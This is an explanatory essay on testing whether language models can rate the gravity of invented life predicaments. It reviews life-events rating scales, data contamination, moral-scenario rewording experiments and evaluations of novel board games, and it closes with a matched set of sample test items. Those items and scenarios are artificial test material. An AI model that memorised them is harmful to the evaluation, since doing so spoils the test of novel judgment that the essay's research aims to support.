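# Testing whether language models can judge the gravity of life situations nobody has described

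## What the test asks, and why familiar life events cannot answer it

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people bring them troubles such as a diagnosis, an eviction notice, or a brother who has stopped answering the phone. A sensible reply depends on some idea of how bad the trouble is. Models often produce fitting replies, but a reply alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Millions of people have written about divorce and losing a job, so a model could get those right by repeating what they wrote.

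To keep a model from relying on a stored answer, a tester can invent a predicament that appears nowhere in the training text (the text the model learned from), have people rate how grave it is, and check whether the model's rating still agrees with theirs.

In this test, gravity means how serious a situation is for the person it happens to, as expressed in a rating or a ranking. It doesn't include how badly anyone behaved; a theft can be contemptible but do its victim little harm. The test uses the ratings or rankings people give, and the definition doesn't require a true amount of gravity behind them.

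### Sixty years of rating life events

Psychologists have collected numbers of this kind since the 1960s. The best-known set is the Social Readjustment Rating Scale, which two American doctors, Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, published in 1967, hoping to predict who would fall ill after a period of upheaval. *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes how Holmes and Rahe built it. They gave marriage an arbitrary value of 500 and asked 394 people to rate 42 other events against it by how much readjustment each required. They then averaged the answers and divided by ten, which put marriage at 50. The death of a spouse scored 100, divorce 73, dismissal from work 47 and a minor violation of the law 11, the lowest score.

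To use the scale, a person ticks whatever has happened to them over the past year, say, and adds up the weights. The death of a spouse, trouble with the boss and a change of address make 100 + 23 + 20 = 143. Rahe found that people with about 150 points tended to stay healthy over the following year, while those who fell ill had typically scored above 300. (Life events are a weak predictor all the same. One review that Wallace and colleagues cite put their share of the variation in illness at no more than 9%.)

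Holmes and Rahe told their raters to ignore whether an event was welcome, so their scale measures readjustment and only approximates gravity. Marriage, at 50, ranks above being fired, and "outstanding personal achievement", at 28, ranks above trouble with the boss. The approximation is best near the top of the list, where almost every event is bad.

In early 2021 Wallace and colleagues put the events to 540 adults, most of them in the United Kingdom, aged from 18 to 84. This time the raters used a scale from 0 to 100, with marriage at 50. A few of the results:

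| Event | 1967 weight | 2021 average |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse or life partner | 100 | 86.8 |
| Divorce | 73 | 67.9 |
| Detention in jail | 63 | 76.9 |
| Losing a job | 47 | 61.0 |
| Pregnancy | 40 | 64.7 |
| Foreclosure or repossession | 30 | 62.4 |
| Minor violation of the law | 11 | 22.1 |

Most weights rose between 1967 and 2021. The weight for the death of a spouse fell, but raters could not go above 100, so its average had to fall unless every rater gave the maximum. The order of the events changed less than the weights did. Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree, was 0.751, where 1 means the same order throughout and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, this means the two groups of raters put about seven in eight pairs of events in the same order. For the financial events alone, however, the old and new weights showed no significant association.

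The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. In the update, ratings for 38 of the 43 events ranged from 0 to 100. Simply Psychology's *Social Readjustment Rating Scale (SRRS)*, a popular teaching page, objects that a divorce is extremely stressful for some people and a relief for others.

### Why agreement with the scale shows little

Suppose a tester asks a model to rate life events, and it answers 100 for the death of a spouse, 73 for divorce and 47 for dismissal. These ratings match Holmes and Rahe's exactly, but the match is almost no evidence of judgment, because the weights are all over the web. Lakeman's *Social Readjustment Rating Scale (SRRS)* lists them on a classroom handout. University at Buffalo's *Holmes-Rahe Life Stress Inventory* prints them with instructions for adding up a score. The textbook publisher Macmillan has them in an online table, and tutor2u's revision page,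 *Social Readjustment Rating Scale*, gives students a handful to remember.

Some of these pages even treat the readjustment scores as measures of gravity. The site tutor2u tells students that the raters judged the events' "severity", and Simply Psychology takes the weight of 100 to mean that a spouse's death is the most stressful event on the list. A model trained on such pages would already have seen the numbers presented as the answer to the tester's question.

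The evidence on whether models have memorised this scale is indirect, because it comes from other questionnaires. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires covering personality, values, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism. In one task, the models had to fill in the most informative word of a questionnaire item, which had been hidden. GPT-5 got 79% of the words right, and the average model got 39%. In another task, the models had to give the official score for each possible answer, including answers to reverse-scored items, and GPT-5 was off by 0.01 of a point on average. Several of the newer models could also pick answers to produce a score chosen in advance, missing it by 0.1 or 0.2 of a point.

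Some of the hidden words can be guessed from the rest of the sentence, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that they had no uncontaminated model for comparison. But the signs of prior exposure were strongest for two questionnaires that, they suggest, are more available online and more common in research on language models. By that reasoning, models have probably also seen the life-events scale, which has more than 6,000 citations and circulates in student handouts. This is an inference, because Han and colleagues did not test that scale.

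Collecting new ratings of the same events would not help much. The 1967 list agrees with the ratings that 540 people gave in 2021 for the British update at a tau of 0.751, so a model that had memorized the list could reach that level of agreement without judging the events.

Memoirs and advice columns in which people describe what their divorce did to them are a larger source of leakage than the list, and they would remain in the training text even if every copy of the list were removed. Rewording the events, as researchers have done with moral scenarios, changes only how a familiar event is described, so the test has to exclude familiar events altogether.

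### Retrieval, extrapolation and the octopus

Retrieval means answering from stored text about the same or an equivalent situation. Extrapolation means judging a situation that stored text does not settle. Most answers probably fall somewhere between the two.

A model can rate "a man loses his job" mostly by retrieving what has been written about job loss. Retrieval helps somewhat less with a lighthouse keeper who loses his job because the harbour has silted up, since he may also lose his home and a good rating has to account for that. It helps even less with a man who spent eleven years learning a whistled language, the only one his mother-in-law will use with him, and can no longer whistle because of a dentist's slip. A model could still draw on plenty of text about in-laws, dentistry and people who lose their speech, as a person would. But probably none of that text includes a judgment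 of how bad this loss is for him, so the model would have no stored answer to retrieve.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) predicted that a learner with only text would fail on new situations. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never visited the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B.

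The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies as B used to reply to similarly worded messages, with "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear comes after A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus fails because no earlier exchange helps it answer.

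The story illustrates an argument about form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, for Bender and Koller, is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only the form, so they argue that no amount of it can teach the relation. Even an enormous amount of text would not be enough, they say, because people constantly form new things to say about their changing lives, and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. They also tried the bear scenario on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

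Applied to judgments of gravity, the story implies that a learner trained only on text will rate a novel situation as it would the familiar one with the most similar wording. For example, it would give a man who can no longer whistle the same score as a man with toothache. Testers should therefore look for this mistake.

How much the octopus proves is in dispute. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends that students who read Bender and Koller's paper also work through the natural counter-arguments. The analogy is loose for gravity. The octopus fails when somebody needs help with physical objects such as sticks and rope, whereas rating a predicament requires knowing what people mind, which they often write about. Developers also train today's chatbots on human judgments of their answers, and often on images, as well as on raw text. Bender and Koller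 allow that a system might pick up some meaning once its training data tie words to something beyond words. A model that passed the gravity test would therefore be stronger evidence against their prediction about behaviour than against their thesis about meaning.

Another related test provides newer evidence against the forecast. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving examples of correct output. The languages had rules that conflict with the usual patterns of written text. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The octopus's kind of mimicry does not easily explain this result, because familiar patterns often point towards the wrong answer.

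Zimmerman and colleagues claim only an existence proof. Their task also differs from judging gravity, because they spelled out the rule in the prompt, whereas nobody can give a model the rule for how much a lost whistle matters. But they argue that there is "no bright line" between surface patterns, such as which words occur together, and the more abstract patterns that people call meaning. If so, there is little reason to expect a sharp border between retrieval and extrapolation either.

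### The test in outline

The tester first writes a novel situation, a predicament for which no training text contains a description or near equivalent that would settle its gravity. The whistler is a candidate, pending a check. The tester pairs it with a familiar control, a well-documented life event of about the same length, style and expected gravity, such as a botched tooth extraction that leaves a man with a permanently numb lip. A fresh group of people rates both, and the tester keeps their ratings off the web until the models have rated the same texts under the same instructions. Over many such pairs, the tester compares how closely each model's ratings match the human ratings on the familiar controls and on the novel situations. If a model matches people closely on both, retrieval cannot easily explain the result. If it matches them closely on the controls but less so on the novel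 situations, it was probably relying on stored answers. If it matches them poorly on both, that may only mean that the model cannot handle the rating scale.

No published study seems to do all of this for life events. A search of preprints since June 2024 on how models rate the severity of such events found none, though it could have missed one.

Existing work uses real accounts. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures*, Bonanno (2026) had ten experts rate the stress in 20 transcripts of American veterans talking about their return to civilian life. Ratings from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given a definition and a five-point scale but no examples, agreed with the experts' averages at 0.954, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, but the agreement is high.

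*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) compares models with two expert raters who read 187 interviews and estimated how severe each speaker's post-traumatic stress was. GPT-5's estimates were significantly closer than the experts' to what the speakers reported. The experts' ratings were almost perfectly consistent with each other (0.96) but correlated at only 0.44 with the speakers' reports. This should worry anyone who plans to measure gravity, because outsiders can agree about how bad something was and still disagree widely with the person it happened to.

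Neither study used an invented situation, and both post-traumatic stress and leaving the army have whole libraries of text behind them.

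## What the closest experiments have found

Researchers have already run much of this test on judgments other than gravity. In one of two especially useful experiments, people and language models rated how ethical a series of altered actions were. In the other, they judged how fair and how much fun a set of unfamiliar board games would be. These experiments offer only indirect evidence about judgments of gravity.

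### Thirty moral scenarios with the meaning changed

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with people on 464 short moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies, ranging from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. The match held across ages and genders, which encouraged the idea that models could stand in for human participants in such studies.

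Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argued in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that the match came from familiar wording. A learning system should do well on new data that resemble the data it learned from. A language model learns from sequences of tokens (words and pieces of words), so a new sentence resembles an old one when it uses similar tokens. If the model can use only this similarity, changing one word in a scenario should barely change the rating, even when it reverses the meaning.

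Schröder and colleagues cite an earlier failure of this kind. Some models had done well on tests of tracking what a character believes, for example about the contents of a closed container. When Hu and colleagues described the container as transparent, models failed to account for the change and gave absurd answers. Schröder and colleagues also conclude from a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues that any model trained efficiently on observations must fail to respond as people do to some inputs. The proof doesn't identify those inputs.

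Schröder and colleagues put 30 of the scenarios in a common format and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed what happened, sometimes by changing a single letter. In one original, from earlier work by Grizzard and colleagues, Person X cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him. In the new version, Person X does it to shave him.

They recruited 400 people online in the United States, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person rated either the originals or the rewordings, in random order, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and Centaur each rated both versions ten times. Centaur's developers made it by training Llama further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, and claimed that it could simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

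| Rater | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewordings | Correlation between own ratings of the two versions | Average shift between versions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

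All four models agreed with people almost perfectly on the originals and much less on the rewordings. People changed their ratings by more than two points on average, whereas GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same answers twice. Three of the pairs show how far apart they ended up:

| Action, and the change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbour (mosquito) can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
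| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner (key) | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

Llama and Centaur responded more to the changes in wording. After Schröder and colleagues corrected for running several tests, the correlation between each model's original and reworded ratings was not significantly higher than the human correlation. They then checked whether a single line predicting reworded ratings from original ones would fit people and each model together. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both models (p = 0.007 for Llama and 0.003 for Centaur), so the rewording affected them differently from people. Centaur's extra training on psychology experiments made hardly any difference, as its ratings of the rewordings correlated with plain Llama's at 0.92.

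### How much the numbers mean

A model could reach the correlation of 0.53 on the rewordings without noticing a single change, so the score is not evidence of partial success. People's ratings of the originals correlate at 0.54 with people's ratings of the rewordings, because many rewordings kept some of the original's moral flavour. A model that repeated its answers to the originals would therefore score a little over 0.5.

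GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original sentences correlate with people's ratings of the rewordings at 0.52, almost the same as its ratings of the rewordings themselves (0.53). The correlation rises more for Llama (from 0.55 to 0.64) and Centaur (from 0.56 to 0.61), but with only 30 items, chance could easily produce gains of that size.

The near-perfect agreement on the originals is also less impressive than it looks. People's average ratings for the 30 originals are all either clearly bad (−1.96 or lower) or clearly good (2.40 or higher). A rule that gave every good deed one number and every bad deed another would correlate with these averages at about 0.99. The agreement therefore shows that models can tell good deeds from bad ones, but it hardly shows whether they can tell how bad a deed is. This makes the result hard to apply to gravity, because nearly every item in a gravity test is bad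 and the models have to judge how bad.

Schröder and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models may have taken the changed words for typing errors. Someone who gets a message about shaving an elder in order to humiliate him will correct it automatically, and a chatbot that does the same is usually being helpful. Their instructions, the same for people and models, therefore warned that some words might be surprising and some behaviours bizarre, and stated that these were not errors.

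A warning may not stop a model from making such corrections. The models had also seen some example scenarios with ratings, which may have nudged them towards ordinary readings. But the objection doesn't apply to pairs in which both versions make sense. Nobody would read "rightfully convicted" as a typo. Similarly, people thought it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats, while the models rated both unethical.

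Noise in the human ratings is unlikely to be the explanation. People did disagree more about the rewordings, where individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.2, than about the originals, where it was about 1.6. But about 187 people rated each version, so a rewording's average would typically move by only 2.2/√187, or about 0.16 of a point, with a new set of raters. The averages for the 30 rewordings have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so noise makes up less than 2% of the variation between them. The noise ceiling (the highest agreement a model could realistically reach) is therefore close to 1.

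The rewordings have a narrower spread than the originals, whose averages have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so errors of the same size would lower the correlation more on the rewordings. The narrower spread can't explain why the models' ratings moved so little.

The averages also hide some odd human ratings. People gave an average of +1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, with a standard deviation of 2.67. Some of them presumably skimmed the sentence and rated the good deed they expected, which is the mistake the experiment was designed to detect in models. The models did respond to some changes. When copying a classmate's answer sheet became copying a classmate's notes, GPT-4o-mini's rating moved by 1.43 points and people's by 0.97.

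The exact figures could also depend on the prompt. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated a published comparison between human and simulated survey answers under 66 defensible settings and got correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. Schröder and colleagues used only one form of prompt, so the pattern across four models deserves more trust than any single number.

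The age of the models is a more serious limitation. All four were old by 2026, and none is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps at length before answering. Newer models can sometimes follow a rule even when it conflicts with familiar text, as they did with the invented languages of Zimmerman and colleagues. Only ratings from current models can show whether they would still treat the mosquito like the neighbour.

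### Judging games before anyone has played them

The second experiment, from *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does include reasoning models. It uses 121 two-player games in which the players take turns placing pieces on a grid. One is tic-tac-toe, but most are variants that probably don't appear in any training text. In one variant, played on a four-by-four board, a player who gets three in a row loses. In another, played on a ten-by-ten board, ten in a row wins and the second player may place two pieces on their first turn.

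More than 450 people judged the games from the rules alone, and about 20 people answered each question about each game. The first question was about fairness. People estimated how likely the first player was to win if the game wasn't drawn, and how likely a draw was. From these estimates, Collins and colleagues calculated an expected payoff for the first player, from −1 (certain to lose) through 0 (an even game) to 1 (certain to win). Suppose someone thinks that 40% of games will be drawn and that the first player will win 70% of the rest. The first player then wins 42% of all games and loses 18%, for a payoff of 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24.

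The other question was how much fun the game would be, from 0 to 100, compared with other games of this type. Raters could define fun however they liked. The models got lightly edited versions of the same instructions and answered each question 20 times.

Collins and colleagues measured agreement by R², the share of the variation in one set of averages that the other set accounts for. R² is the square of the correlation, so it looks lower than the correlations given for the moral scenarios. The fairness judgments of one half of the human raters agreed with those of the other half at an R² of 0.82, or a correlation of about 0.91.

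Models that answered immediately matched people's fairness judgments poorly, and their judgments were closer to one another's than to people's, even when the models came from different companies. Collins and colleagues suggest that the models had learned similar biases from shared training data. In a gravity test, the same pattern on the novel situations would be a warning sign of retrieval. Writing out some reasoning first brought these models somewhat closer to people, and reasoning models came closer still. The best reasoning models agreed with people almost as closely as one half of the human raters agreed with the other half.

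One of the smaller games shows why reasoning would help. It is tic-tac-toe, except that the first player places two pieces on the first turn and so can always win. A model that judged it by its resemblance to ordinary tic-tac-toe, which is a draw if both sides play well, might call it fairly even. Finding the win takes a few steps of reasoning. If the first player takes the centre and a corner, the second player has to block the opposite corner. The first player then takes another corner, which threatens two lines at once, and the second player can block only one.

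People gave that game an average payoff of 0.54, whereas GPT-5 gave it exactly 1. People saw the advantage but didn't treat it as decisive.

The same pattern held across the whole set of games. For 78 of them, Collins and colleagues could calculate or closely estimate the payoff under perfect play. People's judgments agreed with these payoffs at an R² of 0.62. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 reached 0.31 when it answered at once and 0.38 when it wrote out its reasoning, o1 reached 0.50, o3 reached 0.71 and GPT-5 reached 0.82. Up to o3, the models that came closer to the payoffs also came closer to people's judgments. GPT-5 came closer to the payoffs than o3 did, but matched people's judgments less well.

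The instructions partly explain this, because they told everyone to assume that both players played "reasonably". In a follow-up, Collins and colleagues changed this to "optimally" for some of the models. o3's answers then came about as close to perfect play as GPT-5's, while GPT-5's answers got hardly any closer. So o3 could work out the best play but had not based its answers on it when the question was about ordinary players. Collins and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 struggled to predict judgments that fall short of perfect play.

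They describe this as an initial analysis, and the trend rests on a few models from one company. GPT-5's answers also sometimes depended heavily on how much reasoning it did. In a game on a five-by-five board where three in a row wins but the first player can only win diagonally, it rated the first player's prospects at −0.63 with low reasoning effort, −0.21 with medium and 1.00 with high. People rated them at 0.12. But across all the games, more reasoning effort did not bring GPT-5's answers closer to people's.

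### Fun, analogies and effort

Fun is harder to rate, because the rater first has to decide what makes a game fun. Models that answered at once again matched people's judgments badly, and those that reasoned first generally did better. More advanced models did not reliably come closer to people on fun, although they had done so on fairness, at least up to o3.

Collins and colleagues break the judgment of how fun a game is into three steps: choosing which factors matter, estimating how the game does on each, and combining the estimates. They used o3 to check which factors six models mentioned in their written reasoning about fun. Almost every text mentioned challenge and strategic depth. Balance appeared in 48% of Llama's texts and 86% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and game length in 53% of Llama's and 91% of DeepSeek R1's. If models consider different factors, their scores are likely to differ. People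 disagreed too. For some games, their ratings formed two clusters, which an average would hide and most of the models failed to reproduce.

The models' written reasoning also suggests that they assessed new games mostly by comparing them with familiar ones. When R1 and two Gemini models assessed how fun a game was, they compared it with a known game in at least 94% of their texts and simulated turns of play in 11% to 41%. When they assessed fairness, they made fewer comparisons and simulated play slightly more often. These figures are rough because o3 read each text only once, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced its answer.

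That can work well, and people surely do it too. It goes wrong when a model carries over a feature of the old game that the new one lacks. R1 rated a game in which four in a row wins on a board four squares high and nine wide. The rules contained nothing about dropping pieces into columns, but the general instructions named Connect 4 as a similar game, and R1 reasoned as though the pieces stacked up from the bottom. It concluded that vertical wins would come too easily and gave the game 38 out of 100, which Collins and colleagues consider too low.

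This is the kind of error to look for when models judge novel misfortunes. A model may sensibly compare the whistler to a man who has lost his voice, for example, but then carry over a consequence that doesn't apply, since the whistler can still talk to everyone except his mother-in-law.

The results from the games give little support for using the length of a model's reasoning to tell whether it recognises that a situation is new. Collins and colleagues counted how many features separated each game from tic-tac-toe, and found no measurable link between that count and how much the models reasoned. The models also generally reasoned far less when judging fun than when judging fairness, although fun is the vaguer question.

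### Emotions in generated stories, and the results of surveys

An older experiment is closer to the subject of gravity because it concerns what events mean to the people they happen to. For *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a language model filled in a template for short stories. In one story, Amy is applying to college. Depending on the version, she wants to go to the local state college or a private one, she believes that she can influence the decision or that it is mostly luck, and one of the colleges accepts her. Readers get all but one of the elements and have to supply the missing one. They might learn what Amy wanted and what happened, and choose the emotion she feels.

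The team made 1,280 questions from 20 background stories. Half of the questions included a picture of a facial expression. The team collected about 20 answers to each question from a pool of 567 people, and tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The score was the share of answers that matched the majority's. On the text-only, four-option questions about emotions in stories like Amy's, the average person matched the majority of the other people 64% of the time, and Claude did so 62% of the time. In another set of stories, about danger and surprise, Claude was better than the average person at inferring what had happened (89% against 76%) but worse at inferring whether the character had felt safe (61% against 70%). A model can beat the average person without having better insight, because it only has to pick the most common answer each time, while individual people give their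 own opinions. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with the majority by 6.9 percentage points on average.

Newer models replaced these long ago, and the stories described familiar situations in new words. College rejection is among the best-documented disappointments, so the high scores could reflect retrieval from training data.

One of the side results is less dated. Gandhi and colleagues used psychological theory to assign an emotion to each story before asking people to choose one. In the stories about danger and surprise, the theory's label matched people's choices only 41% of the time, although people agreed with one another 69% of the time. A tester who calculates gravity from a theory of what makes events distressing, instead of using human raters, should expect similar mismatches with people's judgments.

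Hewitt and colleagues instead tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of experiments. As Cummins describes it, they took the materials of 70 nationally representative survey experiments, had GPT-4 answer as a series of participants with given demographic profiles, and compared the effects in its answers with those in the real data. The correlation across 476 effects was 0.85, and GPT-4 did at least as well on average as human forecasters. It tended to overestimate the effects, so its predictions had to be scaled down.

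GPT-4 may have read some of the published results, so a single figure for the whole collection cannot separate prediction from memory. The informative experiments are those whose results were still unpublished when OpenAI assembled the training text. Even then, only the results are sure to be new, because people may have argued about the issues in the survey for years.

### From ethics and games to gravity

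Judging gravity is probably more like judging how fun a game is than how fair it is. When the lighthouse keeper loses his job, someone can work out that he may lose his home as well, much as a player can work out that one block won't stop two threats, but no one can calculate how much the home matters to him. If the games are a guide, reasoning should help models work out the consequences, but help less dependably with judging how much they matter. A tester could find out which of these steps went wrong by adding a second version of each description that spells out the consequences.

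GPT-5's departure from people's answers would be much harder to interpret in a test of gravity. Collins and colleagues could check that GPT-5 had moved towards a better answer because most of their games had one they could calculate or estimate. Suppose that people put the whistler's loss at 60 out of 100 and a new model puts it at 20. The model may have foreseen that he and his mother-in-law will find another way to talk, or it may not have understood why the loss matters, and there is no correct value to check its answer against. The wording of the question also matters. Changing "reasonably" to "optimally" changed o3's answers, so a model may answer differently when asked how grave a loss is than when asked to predict what most people would say.

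The moral scenarios suggest a baseline for testing judgments of gravity. For each novel situation, the tester can find the familiar event with the most similar wording and use people's rating of that event as the prediction. For the whistler, that event might be the botched tooth extraction. If a model's ratings are no more accurate than these predictions, it may only be repeating its answers for familiar events, as GPT-4o-mini in effect did with the changed scenarios. This method works even if ethics and gravity have nothing else in common.

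The four models' poor performance is weaker evidence about how well models judge gravity. Each changed scenario closely resembled an original that could mislead the models, whereas no well-known story is one letter away from the whistler's. Many of the changed scenarios weren't novel either. People have written plenty about trapping rats, so a model that read the word "rats" correctly could have retrieved a suitable answer. The experiment mainly tested how closely the models read. To judge a new situation, a model has to read closely and also work out how grave the situation is.

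A tester could run the same check on misfortunes. "A violinist loses her hearing" is far graver than "a violinist loses her hearing aid", though the sentences differ by only one word. A model that rated them alike would fail this preliminary check. A model that told them apart could still be recalling its training data, because people have written about both situations.

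## Writing situations nobody has described

Situations that nobody has written about are hard to invent, because most ways of making a situation new also make it strange, and raters may respond to the strangeness.

Suppose a man learns that for eleven years his neighbours took turns writing him letters, pretending to be his lost brother. In the matched mild version, they took turns writing him anonymous birthday cards. Both versions are invented, and nobody has rated them or checked whether they are new. The first may well not be, since families in fiction have faked letters from a dead son to spare his mother. A model could use a story like that to judge how grave the man's discovery is.

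The mild version controls for strangeness. In both versions the neighbours keep up something odd for eleven years, so anyone who responds only to the oddness will rate the two alike.

### Four ways to make a situation new

An author can make a single situation new in at least four ways. (Joining familiar misfortunes into a compound situation is a separate technique.) The letters story could take any of these forms:

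| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a detail that reverses the meaning | A man's neighbours took turns writing him letters *about* (*as*) his lost brother. |
| Invent a custom or institution | In a man's town, neighbours write to a missing person's family in that person's name, and stop only when somebody finds a body. After eleven years, the letters from his brother stop. |
| Assume a technology that does not exist | The neighbours wrote the letters with a pen that gives whoever holds it the brother's memories. |
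| Use circumstances that arose after the model's training ended | A new law makes it a crime to write as a missing person, and the man has to decide whether to report his neighbours. |

Changing a detail mainly tests close reading. A rater who misses the word "as" will think the situation describes a kindness, so a reading mistake can look like a judgment about gravity. A pair written by Schröder and colleagues has the same structure. In the original version, Person X always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the new version, Person X pays them off before buying food for their children. People rated the new version as far less ethical (−0.32, against 2.56), while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. A tester can ask afterwards who wrote the letters, to separate raters who misread the text from those who understood it and didn't mind.

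An invented custom tests whether the model can apply a rule it has just read, as the invented board games did. In the example, the reader has to work out that the brother is dead. After that the judgment is familiar, because people have written a great deal about losing a brother. The gravity is new only if the custom itself creates the loss. Perhaps anyone who answers one of the letters gives up his place at the funeral, and the man answered all of them. But explaining a custom makes the text longer and harder to read, and raters may judge the custom instead of the man's trouble.

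Including a technology that doesn't exist tests whether the model can apply what it has learned about people's concerns to conditions nobody has lived under. The pen could make the discovery better, because the childhood memories in the letters were real, or worse, because the whole street now knows them. Because the pen also makes the story impossible, some raters may refuse to take the loss seriously, and others may rate it high because it is so weird.

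Recent circumstances avoid this problem because they are real. (The law in the table is made up, but an actual item would use a real one.) Their dates also give some assurance that the model hasn't read about them. But the dilemma may still be familiar, since people have agonised for centuries over whether to report their neighbours. Human raters may have followed the news, so unless the item explains what happened, a model could differ from them because it lacks the facts. These items also go out of date, because the next model will have read about the law, and a model with web search can already look it up.

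### Unlikely, impossible and meaningless events

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) had 149 Americans label events as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. The events came from 70 sets, each with one beginning and four endings. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100.

| Intended category | Example: baking a cake inside… | People who chose the intended label | Average likelihood |
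|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable ("nonsense") | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

The percentages and averages cover all 70 sets, not just the cake. Most of the disagreement was between neighbouring categories. People called 36% of the improbable events probable, which is reasonable for the airfryer example. They also called 24% of the impossible events nonsense. This is a bigger problem for an author who wants to use the pen example, because someone who finds a situation meaningless can't say how grave it is.

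A likelihood slider won't reveal which items have this problem, because people gave impossible and nonsensical events almost the same score. The tester should ask a separate group of people to label each situation, and drop any that many of the labelers call nonsense. The plain letters story is probably safe, since it is only improbable.

Using a language model to measure the strangeness would be cheaper. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, so a tester could pair situations with similar probabilities. Hu and colleagues found some support for this. On average, the probabilities from five models separated probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable endings, and they helped to predict people's likelihood ratings. A program that only counted word sequences in a huge collection of text could not tell the four categories apart.

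But the probabilities are least dependable for unlikely yet possible events, which a gravity test needs most. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five models pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. When one sentence was impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), the models gave the sensible one a higher probability in 93% to 98% of pairs. When one was unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"), they did so in only 74% to 84%. People's average ratings were higher for the sensible sentence in all of the pairs with an impossible sentence and 95% of those with an unlikely one. The perfect score is partly due to Kauf and colleagues excluding raters who didn't clearly prefer the possible sentences.

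Related words can even lead a model to give an impossible sentence a higher probability than an unlikely one. Most people would say that an explorer is unlikely to give a car a parking ticket and that a brake cannot, but "brake" is related to "car". *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 154 English pairs of this kind, and every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time. Larger models did no better. The probability of a sentence also depends on how common its words are.

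The models may nonetheless contain the right information. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity on different kinds of sentences, such as probable and impossible ones, and averaged the differences to get a direction that separates the two kinds. In models with at least two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and often much better. For example, only 5% of people thought it possible to stay awake for five years. The predicted figure was 60% using one model's sentence probabilities and 25% using its internal directions.

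All this work used raw models and didn't ask them any questions, so it doesn't show that a current chatbot would misjudge the letters. It does show that a tester should have people judge how strange a situation is instead of relying on sentence probabilities. It also gives a reason to match the vocabulary of the two versions, because if the words of one go together much better than those of the other, a model may respond to that instead of to what happened.

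### From one story to a matched set

Here are the letters and the cards written out as test items, each with a familiar control.

| | Grave | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | A man's brother disappeared. For eleven years the man received letters bearing his brother's signature, and he answered every one. He has now learned that his neighbours took turns writing them. He still does not know whether his brother is alive. | A man's brother emigrated. For eleven years the man received birthday cards bearing no signature, and he kept every one. He has now learned that his neighbours took turns writing them. He still does not know which neighbour had the idea. |
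| Familiar | A man married young. For eleven years his wife told him she worked late on Fridays, and he believed her. He has now learned that she was seeing another man instead. He still does not know whether his son is his. | A man turned fifty. For eleven weeks his friends told him they were busy on Saturdays, and he believed them. He has now learned that they were planning a surprise party. He still does not know which friend had the idea. |

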